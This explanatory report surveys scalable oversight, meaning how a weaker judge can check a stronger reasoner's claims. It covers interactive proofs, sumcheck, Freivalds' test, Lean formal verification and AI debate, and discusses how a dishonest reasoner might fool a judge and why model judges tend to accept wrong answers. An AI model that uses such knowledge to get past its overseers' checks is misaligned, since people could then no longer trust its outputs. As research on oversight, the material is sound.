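# Can a weaker judge reliably check a stronger reasoner's high-level claims?

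## What it means to check a conclusion without its details

People often have to accept or reject a conclusion they could not have reached themselves. Suppose a manager in a county roads department receives an engineer's report on a new bridge, with 300 pages of load tables and joint calculations, which concludes that the design is safe. She has to sign it or send it back, but she cannot redo the calculations and does not know which of them matter most. The engineer may have made a mistake, or may care more about finishing the job than getting it right.

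Versions of this problem appear in several fields. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied how a limited checker can test the claims of a far more powerful prover. Psychologists study how novices rate the work of experts. AI safety researchers work on scalable oversight, which is the problem of how people or weaker AI models can supervise systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

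Terms vary by field. In this report, the *judge* is the weaker party, human or model, who must accept or reject a claim. The *reasoner* is the stronger party, who makes the claim and may be mistaken or dishonest. Theorists call them the verifier and the prover. A *coarse claim* is a high-level conclusion, such as "the design is safe", whose truth depends on many details it does not state. A *fine claim* is a single step, fact or sub-result on which a coarse claim depends, such as "joint 14 can carry its load".

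The manager wants to check the coarse claim without checking every fine claim beneath it. Whether she can do this depends on the kind of coarse claim it is and in what way she is weaker than the engineer.

### Three things called coarse

The bridge report might give only a final answer, that the deck can carry 40 tonnes, without the working. The difficulty of checking such an answer depends on the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as graders of answers to hard mathematics questions. DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, had to decide unaided whether each answer was correct, and its agreement with the true grades was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it only had to compare each answer with the known correct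 one. But having a correct answer to compare against does not always help. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a judge can check the drawing by tracing the loop. Deciding whether the drawing has the same structure as another correct drawing can be much harder.

A coarse claim can also summarize many facts, such as that all 200 joints meet the building code or that most published studies support a method. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who claims that a statistical assumption is justified, where everyone agrees to believe this if a majority of the papers in the field are correct and support it. Each paper then supplies one fine claim, and a majority vote over their truth values decides the coarse claim. A *decomposition* splits a coarse claim into sub-claims and gives a rule for combining their truth values.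 The rule determines how much a single false sub-claim matters, since one bad joint makes "all 200 joints meet the code" false but one bad paper usually doesn't change the majority.

An overall verdict on quality, such as "this is good engineering", depends on details that nobody has listed and a rule for combining them that nobody has written down. Li and colleagues point out that a social science project has requirements not stated in its brief. For instance, the researcher should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one. Even a small verdict of this kind takes work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed experts to decide whether comments on students' faulty programs were valid, since a comment could diagnose the fault correctly and still propose a fix that did not work. Labelling the comments from five models took an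 estimated 200 person-hours.

A method that works for checking one kind of claim may be useless for another. A manager can test "all 200 joints meet the code" by having someone inspect a random sample of the joints. To test "this is good engineering" by sampling, she first needs someone to tell her what parts the claim has.

### Likelier to be true, but no easier to check

A less specific claim has the advantage of being at least as likely to be true as any more specific claim that implies it. If the engineer was in Lyon on Tuesday, he was in France on Tuesday, and "in France" would also be true if he were elsewhere in the country. In symbols, if A implies B, then P(B) ≥ P(A). People often rate the more detailed story as more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

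In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) sampled 20 answers from a model to each question about birth and death dates and places, then trained the model to give the finest answer that at least 16 of the 20 supported. If the samples disagree about Einstein's birthday but agree on 1879, the model should answer "1879". A coarser answer is safer but less informative, so their scoring rule gives it less credit. A correct answer scores 1 for the exact day, about 0.54 for the year, about 0.36 for the decade and 0 for a span of a thousand years. A wrong answer scores −1 however vague it is.

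None of this makes the vaguer claim easier to check. Suppose a colleague tells the manager that the engineer spent Tuesday night at a particular hotel in Lyon. The manager may be able to settle it by calling the hotel. If the colleague says only that the engineer spent the night in France, the manager has no hotel to call, and to show the claim is false she would have to rule out every town in the country.

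Arithmetic gives a cleaner example. "9,991 is not a prime number" follows from the more specific claim "9,991 is 97 times 103". A judge can confirm the second claim with a single multiplication, but a judge who hears only the first has to search for a divisor. Theorists call the factorization a certificate. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition: a problem has certificates if there is a fast checking procedure V such that x is a true instance exactly when some short string w makes V(x, w) accept. Finding w may take the reasoner a lot of work, but the judge only has to run V. If the reasoner gives the coarse claim without w, the judge loses this easy way to check it.

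"In France" is at least as likely to be correct as any more specific location there, but many coarse claims lack this advantage over their details. "All the joints are sound" implies that every joint, including joint 14, is sound, so it can't be more likely to be true than the claim about the most doubtful joint. If each of 200 joints independently has a 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

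### How a judge can be weaker

The manager is at a disadvantage in more than one respect, and research usually reproduces only one or two of them at a time.

The judge may have less computing power than the reasoner. In theorems about provers and verifiers, this is typically the only difference: the verifier can run only computations whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, while the prover has no limit. Experiments loosely approximate this with a judge that sees everything the reasoner sees but is worse at working it out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired a judge that could solve 12.5% of a collection of abstract puzzles with a reasoner that could solve 62.5%. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), the reasoner had a calculator and the judge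 did not.

The judge may instead know less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose simply structured questions on subjects most people haven't learned about, such as 3D bioprinting and mirror-image molecules. Before hearing any argument, their human judges picked the true statement out of two 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

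A judge may instead have less access to the evidence than the reasoner. In Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge differed from the experts mainly in lacking their information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested gaps in both information and skill. On some tasks, the reasoners could read an article, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted and had a tool to confirm that each quotation was genuine. On others, everyone had the same material, but the judge was less skilled.

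An access gap closes once the reasoner produces the right page, but a knowledge gap remains even when the judge has every page. The manager can read the whole load table and still not notice that a coefficient belongs to the wrong grade of steel. So a procedure that draws out hidden evidence may do nothing for a judge who cannot interpret it. Elasky and colleagues suspect something similar in earlier debate experiments, where debate helped less once the judge could read the source text.

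Theorems about computing power have a different limitation, because they assume a verifier who makes no mistakes when checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption for human judges. In its model, a judge's reliability depends on their expertise, the effort they put into a check and the check's mental load. A tired person may be unable to do a check that is trivial for an algorithm. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), model judges working near the limit of their competence may also make mistakes, rejecting good arguments as well as missing bad ones.

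Carro and colleagues accept that every experimental gap between judge and reasoner, including their own, is a stand-in for the one that matters most, between people and far more capable AI systems. Kenton and colleagues expect that gap to span reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge at once. A result about one source of weakness in the judge is therefore a reason to test the others, but doesn't yet show that the same holds for them.

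### Soundness, completeness and false acceptance

Theorists ask two things of a checking procedure. *Soundness* is the guarantee that the judge accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the reasoner does. *Completeness* is the guarantee that the judge accepts a true claim, honestly defended, with high probability. In the form that Shu and colleagues use, with x for the claim:

- Completeness: some prover exists such that, for every true x, Pr[judge accepts] ≥ 1 − ε_c.
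- Soundness: for every prover and every false x, Pr[judge accepts] ≤ ε_s.

Both error terms are constants no larger than 1/3, and repeating the procedure can make them far smaller. Neither guarantee is useful alone, because a manager can achieve perfect soundness by rejecting every report or perfect completeness by signing every one. A fallible judge also faces a tradeoff between the two. Zhang and colleagues observe that each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through but gives a true claim another chance to fail by accident.

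Soundness must hold "whatever the reasoner does", including when the most skilful liar writes the worst report possible. A good track record doesn't establish this, because it is only an average over the reports that happened to arrive.

Soundness limits *false acceptance*, in which the judge accepts a wrong claim. This error should be counted separately because model judges tend to accept wrong claims more often than they reject correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes were acceptances of a wrong answer.

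A judge can have high accuracy, meaning a high share of correct verdicts, without catching any errors. Suppose a reasoner gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Judge A accepts all of them, so it is 90% accurate but catches no errors. Judge B rejects 6 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 8 of the 90 right ones. B is 88% accurate, so it ranks below A on accuracy even though it catches more errors.

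*Macro-F1* corrects for much of this. It is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, so the 10 wrong answers count as much as the 90 right ones. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers the judge put in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of answers belonging in the class that the judge put there). B rejected 14 answers, 6 of which were wrong, so its precision on wrong answers is 0.43, its recall is 0.60, and its F1 is 0.50. A rejected nothing, so its F1 on wrong answers is 0.

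| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Accuracy | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| B, checks imperfectly | 4 | 8 | 88% | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| C, tosses a coin | 5 | 45 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because accuracy rewards a judge who always falls back on the same verdict. But Judge A still scores higher on macro-F1 than a coin does, and the measure weights false acceptances and false rejections equally. Someone responsible for a bridge would not consider those errors equally bad. The false acceptance rate, 10 in 10 for Judge A and 4 in 10 for Judge B, should therefore be reported alongside macro-F1.

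Real models can behave much like Judge A. Jain and colleagues tested 14 language models as judges of those comments on student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would be about 91% accurate, slightly below the 92.5% it would get by accepting every comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that caught the most errors, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments and accepted 83.8% of the valid ones, which would make it about 82% accurate on the same mix.

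Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to experiments that rank oversight procedures by the judge's accuracy. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the reasoner picks an answer and the judge always believes it. If the reasoner is usually truthful, OpenTrust would beat any procedure that relied on a weak judge's own scrutiny, even though it provides no oversight. Such a judge can't measure the reasoner's accuracy either. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that a judge who calls every answer correct will report a score of 100% whatever the true figure.

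### Ways of putting a claim before a judge

In direct judgement, the judge decides without any argument from the reasoner. Kenton and colleagues use this as a baseline, since a procedure that involves a stronger reasoner should do better than the judge alone.

In consultancy, one reasoner gives the judge arguments for an answer, and in many versions it also answers the judge's questions. In the version Michael and colleagues used, the reasoner argues for the correct answer half the time.

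In open consultancy, the reasoner chooses which answer to defend. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) compares this to ordinary training on human feedback, which rewards a model for whatever output the judge finds convincing.

In critique, a second model, called the critic, examines the reasoner's answer and reports flaws to the judge. Elasky and colleagues classify their version as a form of debate. They let the critic agree with the answer as well as attack it, and they warn that critics sometimes report flaws that do not exist.

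In debate, two reasoners argue against each other, usually over several rounds, and the judge decides between them. Carro and colleagues state the premise behind this method, which is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

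## Proofs from one untrusted reasoner

The factor 97 is a certificate that 9,991 is not prime, because the judge can confirm the claim with one division. NP is the class of problems in which every true instance has a certificate that is short and quick to check.

Other claims are harder to certify. Suppose a program that controls a lift reads 40 on-off switches, and the reasoner claims that the program never fails. A single failing setting of the switches would disprove the claim, but a judge who wanted to confirm it by testing would have to try every setting, which takes about 1.1 trillion runs. A particular program may still have a short proof of safety. For example, if it divides only by x² + 1, where x is a real number, one line of algebra shows that it never divides by zero. But theorists conjecture that no proof system has short proofs for every true claim of this kind.

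A claim can be easier to check than it looks. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that every prime number has a short certificate, even though a claim such as "9,973 is prime" rules out every possible divisor and so resembles the claim about the lift.

### A finished answer can be easier to check than one move

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) proved in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* that checking a step towards an answer can be harder for a judge than checking the finished answer. Their example is circuit satisfiability. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes one on-off output from a row of on-off inputs, and the task is to find inputs that turn the output on. The judge checks a finished answer by running the circuit once.

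Now let the reasoner set the inputs one at a time and ask the judge to approve each move. A move is sound if some way of setting the remaining inputs still turns the output on. Take any circuit ψ with inputs u, add one new input x₀, and build a larger circuit:

C(x₀, u) = x₀ OR ψ(u)

At the start the reasoner is safe, because setting x₀ to 1 turns C on whatever the other inputs are. If the reasoner sets x₀ to 0 instead, C is on exactly when ψ is on, so the move is sound only if some setting of u satisfies ψ. To assess this one move, the judge has to decide whether ψ is satisfiable, and ψ could be any circuit.

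This makes judging a move NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem there. Theorists conjecture that no procedure solves such problems in time bounded by a fixed power of their size. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that a stronger conjecture is false. That conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, says that solving a basic form of satisfiability always takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, pointed out that refuting the hypothesis would not establish that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, equals NP.

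Settling for a weaker critic would not avoid the difficulty either. If a fast critic never objected to a sound move and caught an unsound one only 1% of the time, the judge could run it 110 times, with fresh randomness each time, and catch an unsound move with probability about two thirds. That would amount to a fast randomized method for an NP-complete problem, so Sunkaraneni and colleagues conclude that such a critic can exist for every circuit only if theorists are badly wrong about how hard these problems are.

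If the move is sound, the reasoner can easily prove it by carrying on and showing the judge a complete setting that works. So the judge is better off waiting for the finished answer than ruling on the move. Similarly, a chess beginner can confirm a checkmate but can't tell whether a move made twenty turns earlier was a winning one.

The theorem covers only parts like x₀ = 0, where the judge has to decide whether the move leaves a route to success, which depends on everything that might follow. The judge of a line in a proof usually has to decide only whether it follows from earlier lines, and that can be very easy. The theorem also concerns only the worst case. In ordinary programming, an early edit often comes with tests or error messages that give the judge some evidence about it.

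The experiments by Sunkaraneni and colleagues mostly concern finished answers. GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of 500 software repair tasks in a single attempt, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0% of them. Model judges then compared the repairs without seeing the tests used for scoring, and the repairs they picked solved 76.4% of the tasks. With repairs from another model, judges captured 24% of the available gain without access to the surrounding code and 40% with it.

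### Checking a sum without adding it up

A certificate is a single message. In an interactive proof, the judge asks a series of randomly chosen questions and reveals each one only after the reasoner has answered the one before. This lets the judge check some claims that have no known short certificate.

In the sumcheck protocol, the standard example, the reasoner claims to know the total of a polynomial g over all inputs made of zeros and ones. Suppose g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy and all arithmetic is modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The four values are g(0,0) = 0, g(1,0) = 1, g(0,1) = 2 and g(1,1) = 6, so the true total is 9.

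The reasoner begins by adding over y alone and leaving x as a variable X:

g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + (X + 2 + 3X) = 5X + 2

The judge evaluates this message at 0 and 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add to 9. This check alone proves little, since a lying reasoner could send a different line whose two values add to a false total. The judge therefore picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. The message's value at 7 is 5 × 7 + 2 = 37, so the reasoner must now defend the claim that g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 37, which involves two values of g instead of the original four.

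The reasoner's second message is g(7, Y) = 7 + 23Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 30, which add to 37 as they should. The judge picks another random number, say 10, and this time calculates the value itself. The formula for g gives g(7, 10) = 7 + 20 + 210 = 237, which is 35 modulo 101. The second message gives 7 + 230 = 237, the same value, so the judge accepts.

Suppose instead that the reasoner claims a total of 10. The honest message 5X + 2 would fail the first check, so the reasoner has to send a different line, such as 6X + 2.

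| Step | True total, 9 | False total, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 5X + 2 | 6X + 2 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Value at the challenge 7 | 37 | 44 |
| Second message | 7 + 23Y | 7 + 30Y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 7 + 30 = 37 | 7 + 37 = 44 |
| Value at the challenge 10 | 35 | 4 |
| The judge's own value of g(7,10) | 35 | 35 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

The liar passes every check until the last one, and can pass that one only with a lucky challenge. Two different lines cross at most once, so at most one of the 101 possible first challenges makes the false line agree with the true one. If the judge picks it, the false claim turns into a true one and the liar can be honest from there on. Otherwise the liar needs the same luck in the second round. The chance that a false total survives is at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about 2%, for every false total and every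 way of defending it.

The judge has to insist that each message is a straight line, because a dishonest reasoner could otherwise send a high-degree curve that crosses the true line at many points. The reasoner also must not be able to predict the challenges. If it knew in advance that the first challenge would be 7, it could claim a false total of 10 and send 36X + 88. The values of this line at 0 and 1 are 88 and 23, which add to 10 modulo 101, and its value at 7 is 37, the true value. The reasoner could then tell the truth and pass every remaining check.

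With two variables, the judge might as well add up the four values directly. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion values, but the protocol takes only 30 rounds and the judge still evaluates g just once. If no variable in g is raised to a power above one, the chance of error is at most 30 divided by the modulus, or about one in 77 million billion when the modulus is the prime 2⁶¹ − 1.

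Simple sampling is far less effective than sumcheck at catching a single error. Zhang and colleagues describe an organizer who tests a conference schedule by checking one of its requirements at random. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of 200, the check finds the conflict one time in 200. In the sumcheck example, a total that is wrong by 1 fails at least 99 times in 101, because the judge evaluates g at points outside the original four inputs, such as (7, 10).

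### What a judge can check by asking questions

A claim about logic can become a claim about a sum. With true as 1 and false as 0, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. A formula that is true exactly when the lift program fails then becomes a polynomial that equals 1 on each failing input and 0 on every other. Its total over all inputs is the number of failures, so "this program never fails" becomes "the total is 0". The modulus must be larger than the number of possible inputs, because otherwise a large number of failures could leave a remainder of 0. The reasoner can then defend the coarse claim to a judge who never looks at the trillion separate runs.

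Adi Shamir extended this idea into the theorem IP = PSPACE, which states that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of problems for which one untrusted reasoner can convince a fast judge, with the completeness and soundness guarantees given earlier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A certificate for "I can force a win" would seem to need a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent could make. An interactive proof lets the judge check the claim without reading that enormous list.

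Shamir's theorem puts no limit on the reasoner's work, and for many problems in PSPACE even an honest reasoner might need an astronomical amount of computing. Later researchers looked for proofs that a real machine could produce. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines a doubly-efficient proof as one in which the reasoner runs in polynomial time and the judge is faster still. One way to build such a proof is to arrange a computation in layers of simple operations. The reasoner makes a claim about the output, and sumcheck turns it into a claim about the layer below. The reasoner and judge repeat this until they reach the input, which the judge can read. A company that rents computing time from a supplier it doesn't trust can use such a proof to check the result without repeating the work.

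A related result, the PCP theorem, shows that a judge can check a long written proof by reading only a few of its symbols. The reasoner first rewrites the proof in a redundant form. If the claim is false, any proof the reasoner writes in this form has errors in a large share of the places where the judge might look. But the proof has to stay fixed while the judge reads it, or a dishonest reasoner could invent each symbol after learning which one the judge wants to see. To prevent this, Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali had the reasoner first send a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole proof. The judge then asks for a few symbols and confirms that they match the fingerprint.

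Chen and colleagues note that descendants of this method are already widely used. The guarantee is weaker than the one for sumcheck because it holds only against reasoners who lack the computing power to break the cryptography. Theorists call such a protocol an argument instead of a proof.

In all these cases, the judge learns that the reasoner carried out a stated computation correctly. The manager in the roads department could use such a proof to confirm that the engineer's load program produced the figure of 40 tonnes. But the proof would still pass if the program used the strength of the wrong grade of steel.

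### Testing a matrix product with random vectors

Sometimes the judge can check the reasoner's answer without any further help. Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a test for multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The reasoner claims that A times B equals C. The judge fills a column r with random zeros and ones, tossing a coin for each entry. She computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is correct, the two columns always agree.

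Here is a small case with an error in it:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| True product | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| Claimed C | 19, 22 | 43, 51 |

If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the judge rejects C. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the judge misses the error because the 0 in r multiplies the column of C that contains the error. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error.

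For any matrices, each round of the check misses an error with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. With all the other coin tosses fixed, switching rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes row i of Dr by that entry, so at most one of the two equally likely values of rⱼ can make the row zero. After ten rounds with fresh coins, a wrong product passes with probability at most (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024.

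Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. One round of the test takes about 3 million, so ten rounds take about 3% as many. The judge checks the million entries of the claimed product together, without examining how the reasoner got them.

### A perfect judge and a complete specification

The test works because each round uses new coin flips, so the errors of different rounds are independent. Repeated votes from the same fallible judge may not be, because a model that misreads a proof for a systematic reason can misread it the same way every time. Sunkaraneni and colleagues give a bound for a judge who compares a good answer with a bad one and picks the good one with probability 1/2 + σ. If the majority of r votes decides, the chance of a wrong choice is at most e^(−2rσ²). For a judge who is right 60% of the time, 231 votes bring that chance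 below 1%, but only if the votes are independent.

We can reasonably assume that a judge makes no mistakes if it is a computer multiplying matrices, but a person working with a pencil will sometimes slip. If a person had a 2% chance in each round of making an arithmetic slip that causes a false alarm, ten rounds of Freivalds' test would reject a correct product about 18% of the time. Small checks may still suit people better than large ones. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five random checks of a matrix product met the targets for both kinds of error, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort did not. However, they assumed how mentally demanding each task is and did not measure it on people.

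Proofs from a single reasoner also assume that someone has written the problem down completely. In the last step of sumcheck, the judge has to work out g(7, 10) from a formula, and there is no such formula for "this is good engineering". Chen and colleagues point out that these proofs also fail for some computations that consult an oracle, such as a human expert whose answers the judge can request but not derive.

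### When a computer checks the proof

Mathematics comes closest to meeting both assumptions. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI model writes definitions, theorem statements and proofs as computer code. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of a proof against the statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that once the kernel accepts a proof, nobody has to read the proof to know that it establishes its statement. The proof is a certificate in the sense used above, and its length hardly matters as long as a machine can check it.

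That condition can be hard to meet. Anthropic's formalization of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines of code. Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the Lean blog Xena to look at it, and his computer ran out of memory, as he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

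The kernel can also have faults. Xena mentions a past soundness bug in Lean, meaning one that could let the checker accept a false statement. The team that formalized the Poincaré conjecture also checked its proofs with a second, independently written kernel and used a tool that lists the axioms a proof relies on, since anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. People would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If no number can meet a theorem's conditions,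 the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, and the kernel will accept a short proof of it.

OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics papers on October 6, 2026 made this a practical problem. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have concluded that its main theorem had been formally verified.

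Reading the statement can itself be a large job. Lean's main library does not yet define every object that mathematicians study, so a statement may depend on thousands of lines of new definitions. Xena gives the example of the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because an error in the definitions would probably make such a theorem false.

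*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes an attempt to automate part of this reading. One model translated each Lean statement back into literal English and was told to keep any mistakes. Another model compared the translation with the original conjecture and listed differences, such as a missing condition. Lean's library could not express some of the geometry, so the researchers added the missing facts as explicit assumptions. In those cases, the kernel checked only that the conclusion followed from the assumptions. The translation check may save people a lot of time, but it again relies on a fallible judge.

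The proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, shows which checks a machine can do and which are left to the reader. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof on October 26, 2026, and 观点新媒体's *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that Lean had checked it. A mathematician who wants to use the result can leave the individual steps to Lean's kernel, but she still has to read the statement, an inequality that limits the size of a wave over a stretch of time in terms of how the wave began. If the formal version covered only some dimensions, or too narrow a range of exponents, it would be a weaker theorem, and the kernel would still accept its proof.

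Readers can also learn almost nothing from a proof that passes the kernel. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. The experts for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, and the group prepared a clearer one before the public release.

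The clearest account of what a kernel leaves for people to check comes from physics. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to examine the proof before its release. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that they planned to publish the Lean version first and the 1,147 pages of ordinary text later. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

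In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the object OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Existence theorems are especially prone to this problem because they assert only that something meets a list of conditions. If an engineer proves that there is a structure touching both banks of a river, that structure could be a rope, and a manager who wanted a bridge would have to notice that the list of conditions was too short. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

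The experts also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. A kernel cannot detect this, because who had an idea first does not affect whether a proof is valid.

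## Two opposing reasoners and flaws that cannot be found

A proof assistant can only help with a claim stated formally. For a claim like "this bridge is safe", the manager could instead hire a second engineer, as capable as the first, and pay him for any mistake he finds in the report. If he says joint 14 is too weak, she can set the other 299 pages aside and look into joint 14.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. In their debate game, two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss. Irving and his co-authors treat the premise of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

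"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems, Alice and Bob, advising someone on a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali, she would have used it, so the judge can treat this one line of argument as evidence about all the lines the debaters left out. Similarly, a beginner can get a good idea of which of two Go professionals is better by seeing who wins a single game.

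### From a disputed total to a single number

A debate can shrink a dispute, as in this example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6. Bob asks her for the number in each half of the range. Her two answers have to add up to 7, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two, and they carry on until they disagree about whether a single number is prime.

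| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 only | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to confirm that each pair of halves adds up and that 15 is not prime. If the range had held 2²⁰ numbers (about a million), Alice and Bob would have needed 20 halvings instead of 4, but the judge would still have tested only one number. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

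Irving and colleagues use the same idea to measure what debate can do in principle. A fast judge working alone can solve the problems in P. If one reasoner supplies certificates, she can check the problems in NP. Each further turn of argument and reply adds harder problems, and if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the problem's size, debate covers all of PSPACE. The proof is short because every problem in PSPACE can be restated as whether the first player can force a win in a game whose final position is quick to score. Alice and Bob play that game, and the judge scores the final position.

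Shamir's theorem shows that a single reasoner can prove the same claims to the judge, but only by turning each claim into a polynomial that the judge tests at random points. In a debate, the judge checks a step of the original computation. This matters when some steps call for human judgement, which can't be written as a polynomial.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know the correct count for each half, or he can't tell which to pick.

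Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a real judge, an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the debates if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer during the debate.

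### Checking one gate out of a million

Debate rules can make a debater commit to far more than a digit. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have one debater write out an entire computation before the other replies. They call this method cross-examination, and they wanted to know how little of a debate the judge has to read.

The dispute is about the output of a circuit whose layout everyone knows. For example, a four-gate circuit outputs 1 on the inputs a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, but Alice claims that it outputs 0.

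| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a OR b | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | b OR c | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | gate 1 AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (output) | gate 3 AND a | 1 | 0 |

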